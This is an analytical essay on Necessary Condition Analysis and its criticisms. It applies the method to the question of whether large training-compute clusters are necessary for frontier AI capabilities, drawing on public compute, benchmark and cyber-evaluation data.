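Researchers who want to know whether X matters for Y usually run a regression, which fits a line through the middle of the data. The slope gives the average change in Y that goes with a change in X. With several inputs, the usual model adds them up:

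y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In this additive model, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. A necessary input has no substitute, so the model rules out by assumption the necessity that NCA tests for. Dul suggests that multiplication represents necessity better, since one zero makes the whole product zero.

*NCA's statistics*, another chapter of the online guide, puts the contrast in terms of what happens around the line. In a regression, a case can lie above or below the line, and the deviations average out to zero:

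y = f(x) + ε

In NCA, cases can only fall short of the line:

y = f(x) − ε, with ε ≥ 0

Necessary condition analysis (NCA) can put an upper limit on a developer's score but cannot predict the score, because it makes no assumption about how far developers fall below that limit or why.

A regression on all seven invented developers gives a slope of about 14 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and an average score of about 69 at 10²⁶ FLOP. These are reasonable estimates of averages, but the regression line doesn't show the minimum computing power needed for a given score. It reaches 80 at about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a regulator who took that as the minimum for a score of 80 would have missed D, which scored 85 with less than a fifth as much computing power.

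The two lines also react differently to weak cases. If three more developers each use 10²⁷ FLOP and score only 30, the regression slope falls from 14 to about 5, and computing power begins to look unimportant. The peers, the ceiling line and the requirement for a score of 80 stay the same. This is the right result for a test of necessity, because developers who score poorly with many chips don't show that anyone could succeed without them.

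In the data on sales representatives, Dul found that the four traits together explained only about 10% of the variation in sales ability. The regression line for "learning approach" sloped slightly downwards, so a manager looking at averages might have hired people who scored low on it. But its plot had an empty corner, because nobody who scored far below 35 on that trait had reached a sales ability of 80. About 20% of the representatives had too little ambition to reach a rating of 4 (the highest observed was 5.5), and only about 10% of the whole group reached it.

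Dul presents NCA as an addition to regression, not a replacement for it. Regression estimates how much an input usually contributes, but only NCA's ceiling line can show that nobody has achieved the outcome without it.

### Qualitative comparative analysis

Another method, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), does deal with necessity and sufficiency. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed it, and political scientists and sociologists use it mainly to find combinations of conditions that are sufficient for an outcome. A researcher first converts the data into degrees of membership in a set, from 0 to 1. A country might have a membership of 0.8 in the set of rich countries. A condition is perfectly necessary if every case has at least as much membership in the condition as in the outcome. On a plot of the outcome against the condition, all the cases then lie on or below the diagonal from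 the lower left to the upper right.

Vis and Dul (2018), in *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree*, point out that this diagonal is fixed, whereas the position of a ceiling line depends on the cases. QCA allows some cases above the diagonal and summarises how closely the data fit in a "consistency" score. Researchers usually accept a condition as necessary if its consistency is at least 0.90, so the result is yes or no even though the underlying membership scores are matters of degree.

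If the seven developers' computing power and capability scores are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, B, C and D lie slightly above the diagonal, and consistency is about 0.94. A QCA researcher would set the membership scores more carefully than this. Computing power passes the test, so a researcher would conclude that it is necessary for the capability. That agrees with NCA but doesn't show how much computing power a score of 80 requires.

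The methods can also disagree when many cases lie above the diagonal. QCA then finds that the condition is not necessary, while NCA may still find it necessary for the highest outcomes. Dul reports that QCA normally finds far fewer necessary conditions than NCA in the same data.

QCA and NCA can also rank conditions differently. Young and Poon used QCA to study five factors in the success of IT projects, and found that top management support was by far the most important, with a score of 0.97 against 0.70 for the next factor. When Dul reanalysed their data with NCA, high-level planning had the largest effect size (0.33), followed by top management support (0.30), and high-quality project staff had an effect size of 0. The rankings differ because the version of QCA that Young and Poon used ranks a necessary condition higher the closer it comes to being sufficient, while NCA ranks it higher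 the more it limits the outcome.

### Could the corner be empty by chance?

When a plot has only a few dots, its upper-left corner may be empty by chance. In 2017 the psychologist Kimmo Sorjonen and two colleagues used simulations to show that two unrelated variables can leave that corner empty. ERIM, the research institute of Dul's university, accepts this point on its page *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, but replies that a significance test can detect such cases. Dul, van der Laan and Kuik provided one in *A Statistical Significance Test for Necessary Condition Analysis* (2018, in print 2020).

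For the test, the analyst shuffles the seven scores among the developers in every possible way, leaving each developer's computing power unchanged, and calculates d for each shuffle. The shuffled data show what the plot could look like if computing power had nothing to do with capability. The p value is the share of shuffles in which d is at least as large as in the real data.

If a shuffle gives A the score of 95, the ceiling is at the top of the box from the start and d is 0. The largest d that any shuffle can produce is 0.65. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven scores, but D and F have the same computing power, and so do E and G, so only 1,260 of the resulting plots are different. In 18 of these, d is at least 0.57, which gives a p value of 18/1,260, or about 0.014, below the conventional limit of 0.05. If computing power and capability were unrelated, a corner at least this empty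 would turn up about once in 70 times.

Very small studies cannot pass the test. Three cases can be shuffled in only six ways, and the real data are always one of them, so p can never be lower than 1/6. *Data analysis* gives four cases as the minimum for a p value below 0.05, since the lowest possible value is then 1/24. With five cases it is 1/120. Large data sets have too many possible shuffles to check them all, so the software takes a random selection, 10,000 for example. *NCA 5.1.0*, a free package for the statistical language R, does this and also draws the ceiling lines and produces the bottleneck tables.

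The test can detect large effects with fewer cases. In simulations described in *NCA's statistics*, about 30 cases were nearly always enough to detect an effect size of 0.5. An effect of 0.1 needed about 60 cases if they were spread evenly under the ceiling, and about 300 if most were bunched in the middle. Researchers studying frontier AI developers would struggle to find even 30 cases, so they could easily miss a real but modest requirement.

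A high p value means the empty corner could easily be an accident. If the p value is low, the two variables are probably related, but X may still not be necessary for Y, because other kinds of relationship can also leave that corner empty. For instance, if more computing power only tended to raise the score, cases with little computing and a high score would be rare, and a small sample might well include none. The chapter therefore calls a low p value "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that X is necessary for Y. The analyst also needs an effect large enough to matter and a causal explanation of why nothing else could replace X.

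## How reliable is a finding of necessity?

For the seven invented developers, NCA gave an effect size of 0.57, a p value of 0.014 and a minimum of 10²⁶ FLOP for a capability score of 80. Suppose an eighth invented developer, H, used only 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that scored 85.

### An eighth developer

H did as well as D with a hundredth of the computing power. H's result sits well inside the corner that used to be empty, and the stepped ceiling line now passes through only developers A, H and E. The box still has an area of 300. The strips under the line have heights of 0, 65, 65 and 65, which add up to 195. The empty corner has shrunk from 170 to 105, so d is 105/300, or 0.35.

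| | Seven developers | With H added |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size (d) | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| p value | 0.014 | 0.086 |
| Minimum compute for a score of 60 (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Minimum compute for a score of 80 (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Minimum compute for a score of 95 (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

The effect is still "large" by Dul's benchmark, but the compute required for a score of 80 has fallen a hundredfold. If the capability becomes dangerous at a score of 80, a rule covering training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would have applied to D but would not apply to H. Policymakers should therefore track the required level rather than the effect size.

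The effect size changes so little because it averages over the whole box. Of the remaining empty area of 105, 75 lies between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, where A, with a score of 20, is the only developer. If the analyst leaves A out, the effect size drops again, to 0.20, although H still needed just as much computing power.

The p value is now above 0.05, so by the usual rule the empty corner could be due to chance. This hardly matters for a score of 80, since one genuine case is enough to show that 10²⁶ FLOP isn't required. The straight ceiling line is more misleading. If the analyst fits it to A, H and E, it puts the requirement for a score of 80 at about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 35 times what H used.

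The analyst should first check that H is genuine. Its developer may have used chips it didn't declare, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Dul suggests correcting such errors, or dropping the case if they can't be corrected. That rule does little harm in a large survey, but in this example, dropping H because nobody can verify it would raise the requirement back to 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be safer to report the figures with and without H.

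### Empty corners where nothing is necessary

Skewed data can cause the opposite mistake, finding a necessary condition where there is none. A variable is positively skewed if most of its values are low and a few are very high, and negatively skewed if most are high and a few are very low. If the input is negatively skewed and the outcome positively skewed, few cases will have a low input and few will have a high outcome, so hardly any will have both, even if the two are unrelated.

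In *Necessity as a Function of Skewness* (2017), Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin measured how large this effect can be. They simulated 245,000 data sets of unrelated variables, with sample sizes from 50 to 12,800 and seven degrees of skewness for each variable. The formula they fitted to the results gives a d of about 0.04 when neither variable is skewed and about 0.49, which would count as a large effect, at the most extreme skewness they simulated (−1.47 for the condition and 1.47 for the outcome).

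Data on AI could easily have this shape. A list of well-known models contains few that took little computing power to train, and few models of any size have a dangerous capability.

The three critics applied their formula to a published NCA study of intelligence and creative achievement, which had found an effect size of 0.25 in a sample of 1,594 people. Creative achievement was strongly skewed (2.2), since most people have little of it. With that skewness and symmetrical intelligence scores, the formula gives an effect size of about 0.34 even when the two variables are unrelated. The critics concluded that the study gave no good reason to think intelligence any more necessary than a random variable with the same skewness. The 0.34 figure is a little uncertain, because a skewness of 2.2 is outside the range they used in the simulations.

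The permutation test is a good answer to this objection because the shuffled data are exactly as skewed as the real data. If skewness alone explains the empty corner, the corner will be about as empty in most shuffles, and the p value will be high.

Ordinary correlation is harder to deal with. Suppose computing power and capability are both normally distributed (bell-shaped), with a correlation of 0.8. Among developers whose computing power is one standard deviation below average, only about one in 740 would have a capability at least one standard deviation above average. In a study of 30 developers, the corner of the plot for low computing power and high capability would almost certainly be empty, although nothing makes such a case impossible. *NCA's statistics* accepts the general point that normally distributed variables have no ceiling, so an empty corner in a sample of them comes only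 from the limited number of cases. The permutation test doesn't help, because the variables really are related and the test will usually detect that.

In a second set of simulations, Sorjonen and Melin generated data in which a high level of the condition guaranteed at least a moderate outcome, but a low level did not rule out a high outcome. The test often gave significant results, which they counted as false positives. Dul, van der Laan and colleagues (2019), in *Necessary Condition Analysis*, replied that a false positive, by definition, can occur only when the variables are unrelated. They argued that these variables were related, so the test was right to reject chance as an explanation.

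The reply is correct as a matter of definition. But nobody seriously thinks that computing power and capability are unrelated, so a policymaker learns almost nothing new about AI inputs from a significant result that rules this out.

Sorjonen and Melin (2023) then argued, in *Necessary condition analysis has either low specificity or low sensitivity*, that the method either accepts too many conditions that aren't necessary or misses too many that are. According to ERIM, they were wrong to treat NCA as only a statistical test. The full method also requires theoretical support and a minimum effect size, such as 0.1, and ERIM says that simulations of the method, correctly interpreted, show good specificity and sensitivity. The minimum effect size does little to prevent false findings of necessity, though, because a strong correlation in a small sample can easily leave more than a tenth of the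 box empty. A preprint, *Questionable necessity effects of basic psychological needs at work*, continues the dispute by challenging significant results that Ding and Kuvaas reported in 2025.

A better way to tell necessity from correlation is to look at the edge of the empty corner. Dul describes a true ceiling as having many cases just below it and almost none just above, whereas with a correlation the cases thin out gradually. His "sharpness" measure is the share of cases close to the line that lie below it, and he gives a value above 0.8 as an example of a good result. The measure needs plenty of cases near the line. It also can't be used with the stepped line, which by construction has no cases above it and so always looks perfectly sharp.

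### A different objection: the other routes

Alrik Thiem argued in 2021 that NCA is not a valid method for finding necessary conditions and that qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) does this better. Dul, Vis and Goertz (2021) replied in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) Does Exactly What It Should Do* that Thiem had misunderstood the method's aims and applied it incorrectly. According to ERIM's summary of the reply, NCA is meant to identify only conditions that are necessary overall, not combinations that are sufficient or conditions that are needed only as part of one such combination (INUS conditions).

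Ilagan and Patungan objected in 2018 that NCA doesn't specify the whole process that generates the data. ERIM gives a similar answer to this objection. It agrees, but says that NCA needs to describe only the empty space above the ceiling.

This defends the method, but it also shows how little an analyst can learn from NCA once a claim has failed. H proves that it is possible to score 85 without 10²⁶ FLOP. The plot doesn't show what H did instead, which is what a government would most want to know. Finding that out would take QCA or just a close study of H.

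### Several explanations for one plot

A scatter plot can't show causation, because the same data can fit several causal explanations equally well. Dul calls this "causal underdetermination". If no company with few chips in a sample has a highly capable model, chips may be necessary. But chips may also only help on average, and the sample may be too small to include the exceptions. Rich companies may buy both chips and the best researchers, and the researchers may make the difference. Or the companies that already had the best models may have attracted the investment that paid for the chips.

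The last explanation is possible if the unit of analysis is a company, but not if it is a single training run, because the computing is done before the model is finished. The other three remain possible in both cases, and we can't tell which is right from calculations on the same plot. Dul quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "No causes in, no causes out" and concludes that the choice has to rest on theory.

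Theory is a weak safeguard if the analyst writes it after seeing the plot, which is one reason Dul wants the claim stated first. Even when a claim stated in advance passes one test, greater confidence requires other studies to repeat the result.

Findings about frontier AI are hard to replicate. A second study of the leading developers would involve mostly the same few companies. It could use their later models, but better algorithms may have reduced the computing power needed by then, so a different result wouldn't prove the first one wrong. Testing a different capability might be more informative.

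### Developers who never had to economise

Even a sharp edge and a sound theory can give the wrong requirement if the data leave out the right cases. Dul defines the ceiling for one input, with everything else as favourable as possible, as

f₁(x₁) = sup f(x₁, x₂, …)

where f is the highest outcome that a particular combination of inputs allows, and "sup" means taking the highest value of f over all possible levels of the other inputs. The analyst never observes f. The method assumes that, at each level of x₁, the data include some cases in which the other inputs were favourable enough to reach the ceiling. If they don't, the estimated ceiling is too low and the effect size is too large. This is the coverage assumption.

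When two inputs rise together in the data, the observed ceiling can be well below the true one. In the earlier example, the highest possible outcome is x₁ + x₂. Let x₁ be computing power and x₂ the team's skill, each running from 0 to 1. The true ceiling for a given level of computing power is x₁ + 1, because the best team adds 1. But suppose that x₂ equals x₁ in every case in the data, because the same rich companies have both. The highest capability anyone reaches with computing power x₁ is then 2x₁.

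| | Ceiling in the data (2x₁) | True ceiling (x₁ + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size (d) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Computing power required for a capability of 1 | 0.50 | Not necessary |
| Computing power required for a capability of 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The data double the effect size and make computing power look necessary for a capability that a first-rate team could reach with almost none. A larger sample of the same companies would lower the p value and make the analyst more confident in the wrong ceiling line, without correcting the error.

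Past data on AI may well violate the assumption in this way. The companies with the best researchers have generally had the most chips, and a company with plenty of chips has less reason to have its researchers work on doing without them. Groups with few chips have often also been short of money, data and experienced staff. Many weren't trying to build anything dangerous, so their low scores are weak evidence of what they could have achieved. In the example of the seven developers, B scored 45 with 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling line puts the most anyone could score with that much compute at 45, but B may just have had an average team.

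### What happens after a control

A control on chips creates cases that were missing from the data. Suppose a government halves the computing power of the best company in the example, which had a full supply of both inputs and a capability of 2. The ceiling in the data predicts that its capability will fall to 1. But the company still has its excellent team, so it can reach 1.5. Its capability falls by half as much as the government expected, even before the company changes how it works.

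A control on chips will probably change how companies use them. A company that can no longer buy chips has a strong reason to put its best engineers to work on using fewer, and they may find methods that nobody looked for while chips were plentiful. In that case even the true ceiling moves. Dul assumes that the ceiling shows up in the "natural distribution", meaning data produced under real-world conditions, including whatever determines who gets which inputs. A control changes those conditions. Economists call the more general form of this problem the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the new policy.

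Adaptation can also reinforce the control. A company that loses its chips may lose revenue and then researchers, which would leave it worse off than the ceiling suggests. The net effect is hard to predict from data collected before the control.

An analyst can reduce the problem by looking for developers that were already short of chips but strong in other ways. University groups usually lack large engineering teams and large data sets as well as chips. Chinese companies that have worked under American export controls since October 2022 are better cases, because some of them have had skilled staff, money and a strong incentive to economise. A study that leaves them out has probably set the chip requirement too high.

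### Rare exceptions

In many NCA studies, a single case like H would not be enough to reject the claim. Under the "typicality" view, which Dul takes from physics, the analyst can keep the claim as long as exceptions are rare. The analyst counts the exceptions without assigning them a probability. Dul sets no limit on how many exceptions count as rare, but says that a large number of unexplained cases in the corner is a reason to reject the claim rather than relax it.

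This view is most appealing in large data sets, where odd cases are almost bound to occur. *Must-have, or maybe not?* (Becker, Richter and colleagues, *Journal of Business Research*, 2026) gives an example from an international survey of 20,862 employees. Only 21 of them, about 0.1%, reported both the lowest level of job security and the highest level of job satisfaction, but they were enough to fill the corner and reduce the effect size to zero.

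Their remedy, NCA-ESSE, measures how the effect size changes as the analyst tolerates more exceptions. For each point on the plot, they calculate the share of cases with that much of the condition or less and that much of the outcome or more. The ordinary stepped line marks where this share first rises above zero. They redraw the line where the share reaches 0.5%, then 1%, and so on up to 5%. Ignoring more cases tends to raise the effect size anyway, so they compare the increase with the one expected if the cases were spread evenly over the plot.

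| Share of exceptions tolerated | Effect size in the survey | Effect size if cases were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.167 | 0.031 |
| 1% | 0.250 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.375 | 0.098 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that job security is typically necessary for job satisfaction. But comparing the results with evenly spread data is a weak test, because the two variables are unrelated in such data. Any positive correlation would thin out the upper-left corner and produce larger increases than evenly spread data does. The researchers themselves suggest that later work could use correlated normal data as the benchmark.

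They also drew 10,000 random samples of 300 people from the same survey. In 30.3% of them, ordinary NCA found a significant effect, although the effect in the full data was zero. Becker and colleagues point out that this could mean either that small samples produce many false findings or that a few odd answers hide a real pattern in the full data. Either way, a finding from a small sample may disappear when more cases are added.

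A study of frontier AI would include too few developers for a tolerance of 1% or 2% to have any practical meaning. H alone is one case in eight, or 12.5%. An analyst who set H aside as an exception would return to an effect size of 0.57 and a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the result would look much cleaner than the evidence.

How much an exception matters also depends on the outcome. If 1% of employees are happy without job security, a company that offers security to everyone loses very little by ignoring them. But if 200 groups without large clusters are trying to reach a dangerous capability, and each independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. So even if a group almost always needs a large cluster to succeed, denying clusters to all 200 would probably not prevent the outcome that the government is worried about.

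AI developers can also copy one another in ways that survey respondents can't. An employee who is happy in an insecure job doesn't make anyone else happy, but if H publishes its method, or an engineer takes it to another company, the next developer with 10²⁴ FLOP may score 85 too.

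## Is large-scale computing power necessary for the most capable models?

Testing the chip claim on real models requires each model's training compute and a measure of its capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of both. There is no published NCA of AI inputs, so what follows is only a reading of public data.

This section measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from nearly 40 benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. The data come from a table behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, a short analysis by Edwards and Emberson (2026). The comparison uses 25 model versions released between January 2025 and January 2026 for which the table gives both an ECI score and a figure for computing power.

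### The border in 2025

Six of the 25 are peers, the cases that fix the ceiling line.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2 (September version) | Moonshot | September 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 141.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
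| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

On the stepped ceiling line, a score of 140 requires at least 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a score of 145 at least 4.2 × 10²⁴, and a score of 150 at least 6.6 × 10²⁵. The requirement rises little between 140 and 148, then increases elevenfold between 148 and 150.

Computing power was clearly not sufficient. xAI's Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which in mid-2026 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. It scored 147.4, slightly less than Kimi K2.5, which used about 1/86 as much computing power. GPT-4.5 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored only 137.7.

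When training compute is measured in powers of ten, the effect size (d) is about 0.13, which is only just "medium". Without GPT-5, d falls to about 0.08, below Dul's minimum of 0.1. So whether d reaches the minimum depends on one model, and Epoch AI marks its estimate of that model's training compute as "speculative".

The jump at the top is also doubtful because the uncertainty ranges for the scores of GPT-5 (146 to 158) and Kimi K2.5 (145 to 155) overlap. Kimi K2.5 may be as capable as GPT-5, and in that case no capability level in the data would require more than 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

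Four of the six peers come from Chinese developers, so the data include skilled teams that were short of chips. A study limited to American developers would have put the requirement for a score of 145 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times too high.

### What is missing from the table

No training compute figure is public for any model that scores above 150, so data is missing for the most capable models, which are the ones the claim is about. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both passed 153 before the end of 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159 in April 2026, but their developers haven't disclosed how much compute they used for training.

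The empty corner would be larger than it looks if GPT-5.2 took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but the compute required for a score of 150 would fall sharply if it took only 5 × 10²⁴. The lower figure seems unlikely, but the table doesn't rule it out. Training compute is also unknown for some small models that did well. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 146.9 in April 2025, eight months before DeepSeek-V3.2 reached that level.

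The minimums above could be too high, because some small models have a compute figure but no score. Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models, so its coverage of small ones is less complete. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took only 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If it turned out to score 140, the minimum for that level would fall to less than a fifth of the present figure.

Epoch AI also revises its data. An earlier version of the table listed the first DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Epoch AI later lowered to 3.5 × 10²⁴. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the method behind the index, so current scores may differ from those of May. Twenty-five cases are also too few to detect an effect of about 0.1 reliably, and several of them are versions of the same underlying model.

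I trust the lower part of the border more than the top. Nobody in the data reached 145 with less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and several developers independently came close to that minimum, but the requirement for 150 is little better than a guess.

### Why scale should matter

Scaling laws are the usual causal explanation for the claim. For a fixed training method they imply a requirement and not just a benefit.

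In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind modelled a language model's error in predicting text as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the error that no model of this kind can avoid, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Training takes roughly

C = 6ND

operations. With C fixed, a larger model has to learn from less text, so one error term shrinks while the other grows. The best compromise between them gives the lowest error possible with that much computing:

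L(C) = E + k/Cᵍ, where g = ab/(a + b)

and k is another constant. No division of C between model size and data does better. L(C) is therefore a ceiling line turned upside down, since low error is good, and an analyst can read it in reverse to find the least computing that a given error requires. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, g is about 0.15. Halving the avoidable part of the error then takes about 90 times as much computing.

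DeepMind's Chinchilla reached this line, while its earlier model Gopher fell short. Gopher had 280 billion weights and took 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but DeepMind trained it on far more text and it performed better. DeepMind therefore had enough computing power to train a better model than Gopher, but used it inefficiently.

Anyone can apply the formula for C to a model if its developer publishes the number of weights it uses at a time and the number of tokens it learned from. For Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, these are 22 billion and about 36 trillion, which gives the 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the table. The leading American companies usually publish neither number, which explains why some models have figures and others do not.

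This explanation has two gaps. First, the constants are specific to a training method and a kind of data, so a better method lowers the requirement. Second, the law describes error in predicting text, which doesn't show that a model must reach a certain error before it can, for example, break into a computer network. Much of what makes recent models useful also comes from later training, which the formula leaves out.

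### Do the leaders need all that computing?

A sceptic can make a good case from the same facts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers think this is because xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. If so, methods mattered more than scale among the most capable models.

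The lag behind the leaders is also short. Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (Interconnects, 2026) asks how such a small model could match the leading public American ones. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run. On this view, a giant cluster gives a developer a lead of a few months, or perhaps no lead at all.

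The disagreement is partly about what counts as "large". If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 1,700 chips running for 100 days. That is a small cluster for OpenAI but far more than a hobbyist could obtain. The sceptic has shown that a developer could get close to the frontier without one of the largest clusters, but has not shown that it could do so with no cluster at all.

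The figures for individual training runs also leave out most of the computing done beforehand. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find training recipes that work. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has described such experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. The first project to reach a capability may therefore need many times the computing of its final run, while a follower who reads about the successful recipe can skip many of the failures. Post-training also takes computing, so a developer that scaled up only post-training may still have used a lot.

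Epoch AI reported around the start of 2026 that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. This is consistent with large-scale computing being necessary to reach the frontier first. But American companies have also had more money and, plausibly, more of the most experienced researchers, which could explain their lead.

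### A closer look at cyberattacks

Tests of cyber skills measure dangerous capabilities more directly than ECI scores do, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run several on models that anyone can download.

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. One test had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The other was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

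Of the models AISI names, DeepSeek V4-Pro is the only one for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months earlier.

A single case like this can show that a capability requires less compute than previously thought, but it can't establish a minimum. Here, 10²⁵ FLOP was enough for a skilled developer to reach the level of Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but 10²⁴ might also have been enough. The weaker result on the network attack doesn't show that more training compute was needed, because DeepSeek may have trained the model less on long tasks.

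GLM-5.2 did better, matching Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found the two models' cyber capabilities similar. No figure for GLM-5.2's training compute seems to be public. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

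Data are again missing for the most worrying capabilities. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI makes no prediction about whether open-weight models will repeat them, and neither model's training compute appears in the table. AISI also warns against using these tests to infer other capabilities, so they don't show what a model needs to help with a biological weapon.

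### Counting the teacher

Some models that used little training compute of their own were trained on the outputs of models that used much more. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by training existing ones on the outputs of its R1 model. Epoch AI understandably leaves their compute blank, since there are three possible estimates for the largest of them, which started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

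| What the analyst counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training on R1's outputs (assuming 10 billion tokens) | 4 × 10²¹ |
| The same, plus the training of Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus the training of R1 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

The totals differ by a factor of about 2,500. The model would be an ordinary case at the highest total, but at the lowest it would fall far to the left of every comparable model and might invalidate the border.

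Microsoft's Phi-4 shows how the choice of which compute to count can affect the ceiling line. It came out in December 2024, just before the period above, and scored 131 with 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, scored 129 with about 40 times as much. But Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and including that would make Phi-4's total about 24 times larger.

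Whether to count the computing used to train a distilled model's teacher depends on the claim. If the claim is that nobody can be the first to reach a capability without large-scale computing, the analyst should count it, because somebody had to train the teacher before the student could exist. If the claim is that a particular project can't obtain the capability without large-scale computing of its own, the analyst should leave it out once the teacher is available, because the project doesn't need its own chips to train the teacher. Distillation therefore weakens the claim about followers but not the one about first developers.

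Counting the teacher's computing power is also difficult in practice. The web now contains so much AI-written text that almost every new model has learned something from earlier ones, and nobody can say exactly how much. An analyst could count only teachers whose outputs a developer collected on purpose, but developers don't always disclose this. Some of the peers in the table may therefore have had teachers too, in which case their figures would understate the computing power needed to produce the first model at their level.

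### Training less and thinking longer

Inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, can also replace some of the computing power used in training. A reasoning model uses more inference compute for each question because it works through the problem at length before it answers.

DeepSeek built R1 by training its earlier model, V3, to reason in this way. V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 133.1. R1 came out a month later with a total of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 139.9. Two versions of Qwen3 from July 2025 have the same listed training compute, but the one that reasons at length scored 145.8 and the other 139.1. The gain is nearly seven points in both pairs. R1 also scored higher than GPT-4.5, which answers without this kind of reasoning and took over 100 times as much training compute.

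Longer thinking doesn't explain all of the gain, because the reasoning versions also had extra or different training. But Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, which it notes was roughly when reasoning models arrived.

For someone with a single purpose, the exchange takes little computing power. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. Qwen3 has 22 billion active weights, so 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed for one attempt at the network attack, take about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A million such attempts would take about as much computing as training the model did.

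Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer cuts its training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and that users can make up for the cut by using 10¹⁶ operations on each question instead of 10¹⁴. Total computing falls as long as users ask fewer than about 900 million questions. A company with a popular chatbot answers more than that and would use more computing overall, while a group planning one attack would use far less. The commercial models in the table come from developers with little reason to shift so much computing from training to use, so their training compute may be higher than such a group would need.

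It is uncertain how far the exchange can go. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although it had tokens left. Extra thinking apparently couldn't make up for what it lacked, and AISI can't tell whether that was a particular cyber skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The claim is more plausible if the condition is total compute, including training, any teacher models, and inference, rather than training compute alone. A developer that uses less compute for training and more for inference then no longer counts as an exception. But different people or companies may supply parts of that total at different times, so no single one of them would need all of it. For example, OpenAI might supply the teacher model, a small company might train the student model, and a customer might rent the chips to run it.

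*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats inference as a separate route to dangerous capabilities. If a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a very large amount of compute at inference, the user still needs a large cluster, and a government that already monitors such clusters could detect this use. If a few chips running for a month are enough, a large amount of compute is still necessary in total, but the user's share is too small for a government to find.

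## What happens to the finding when one input can replace another?

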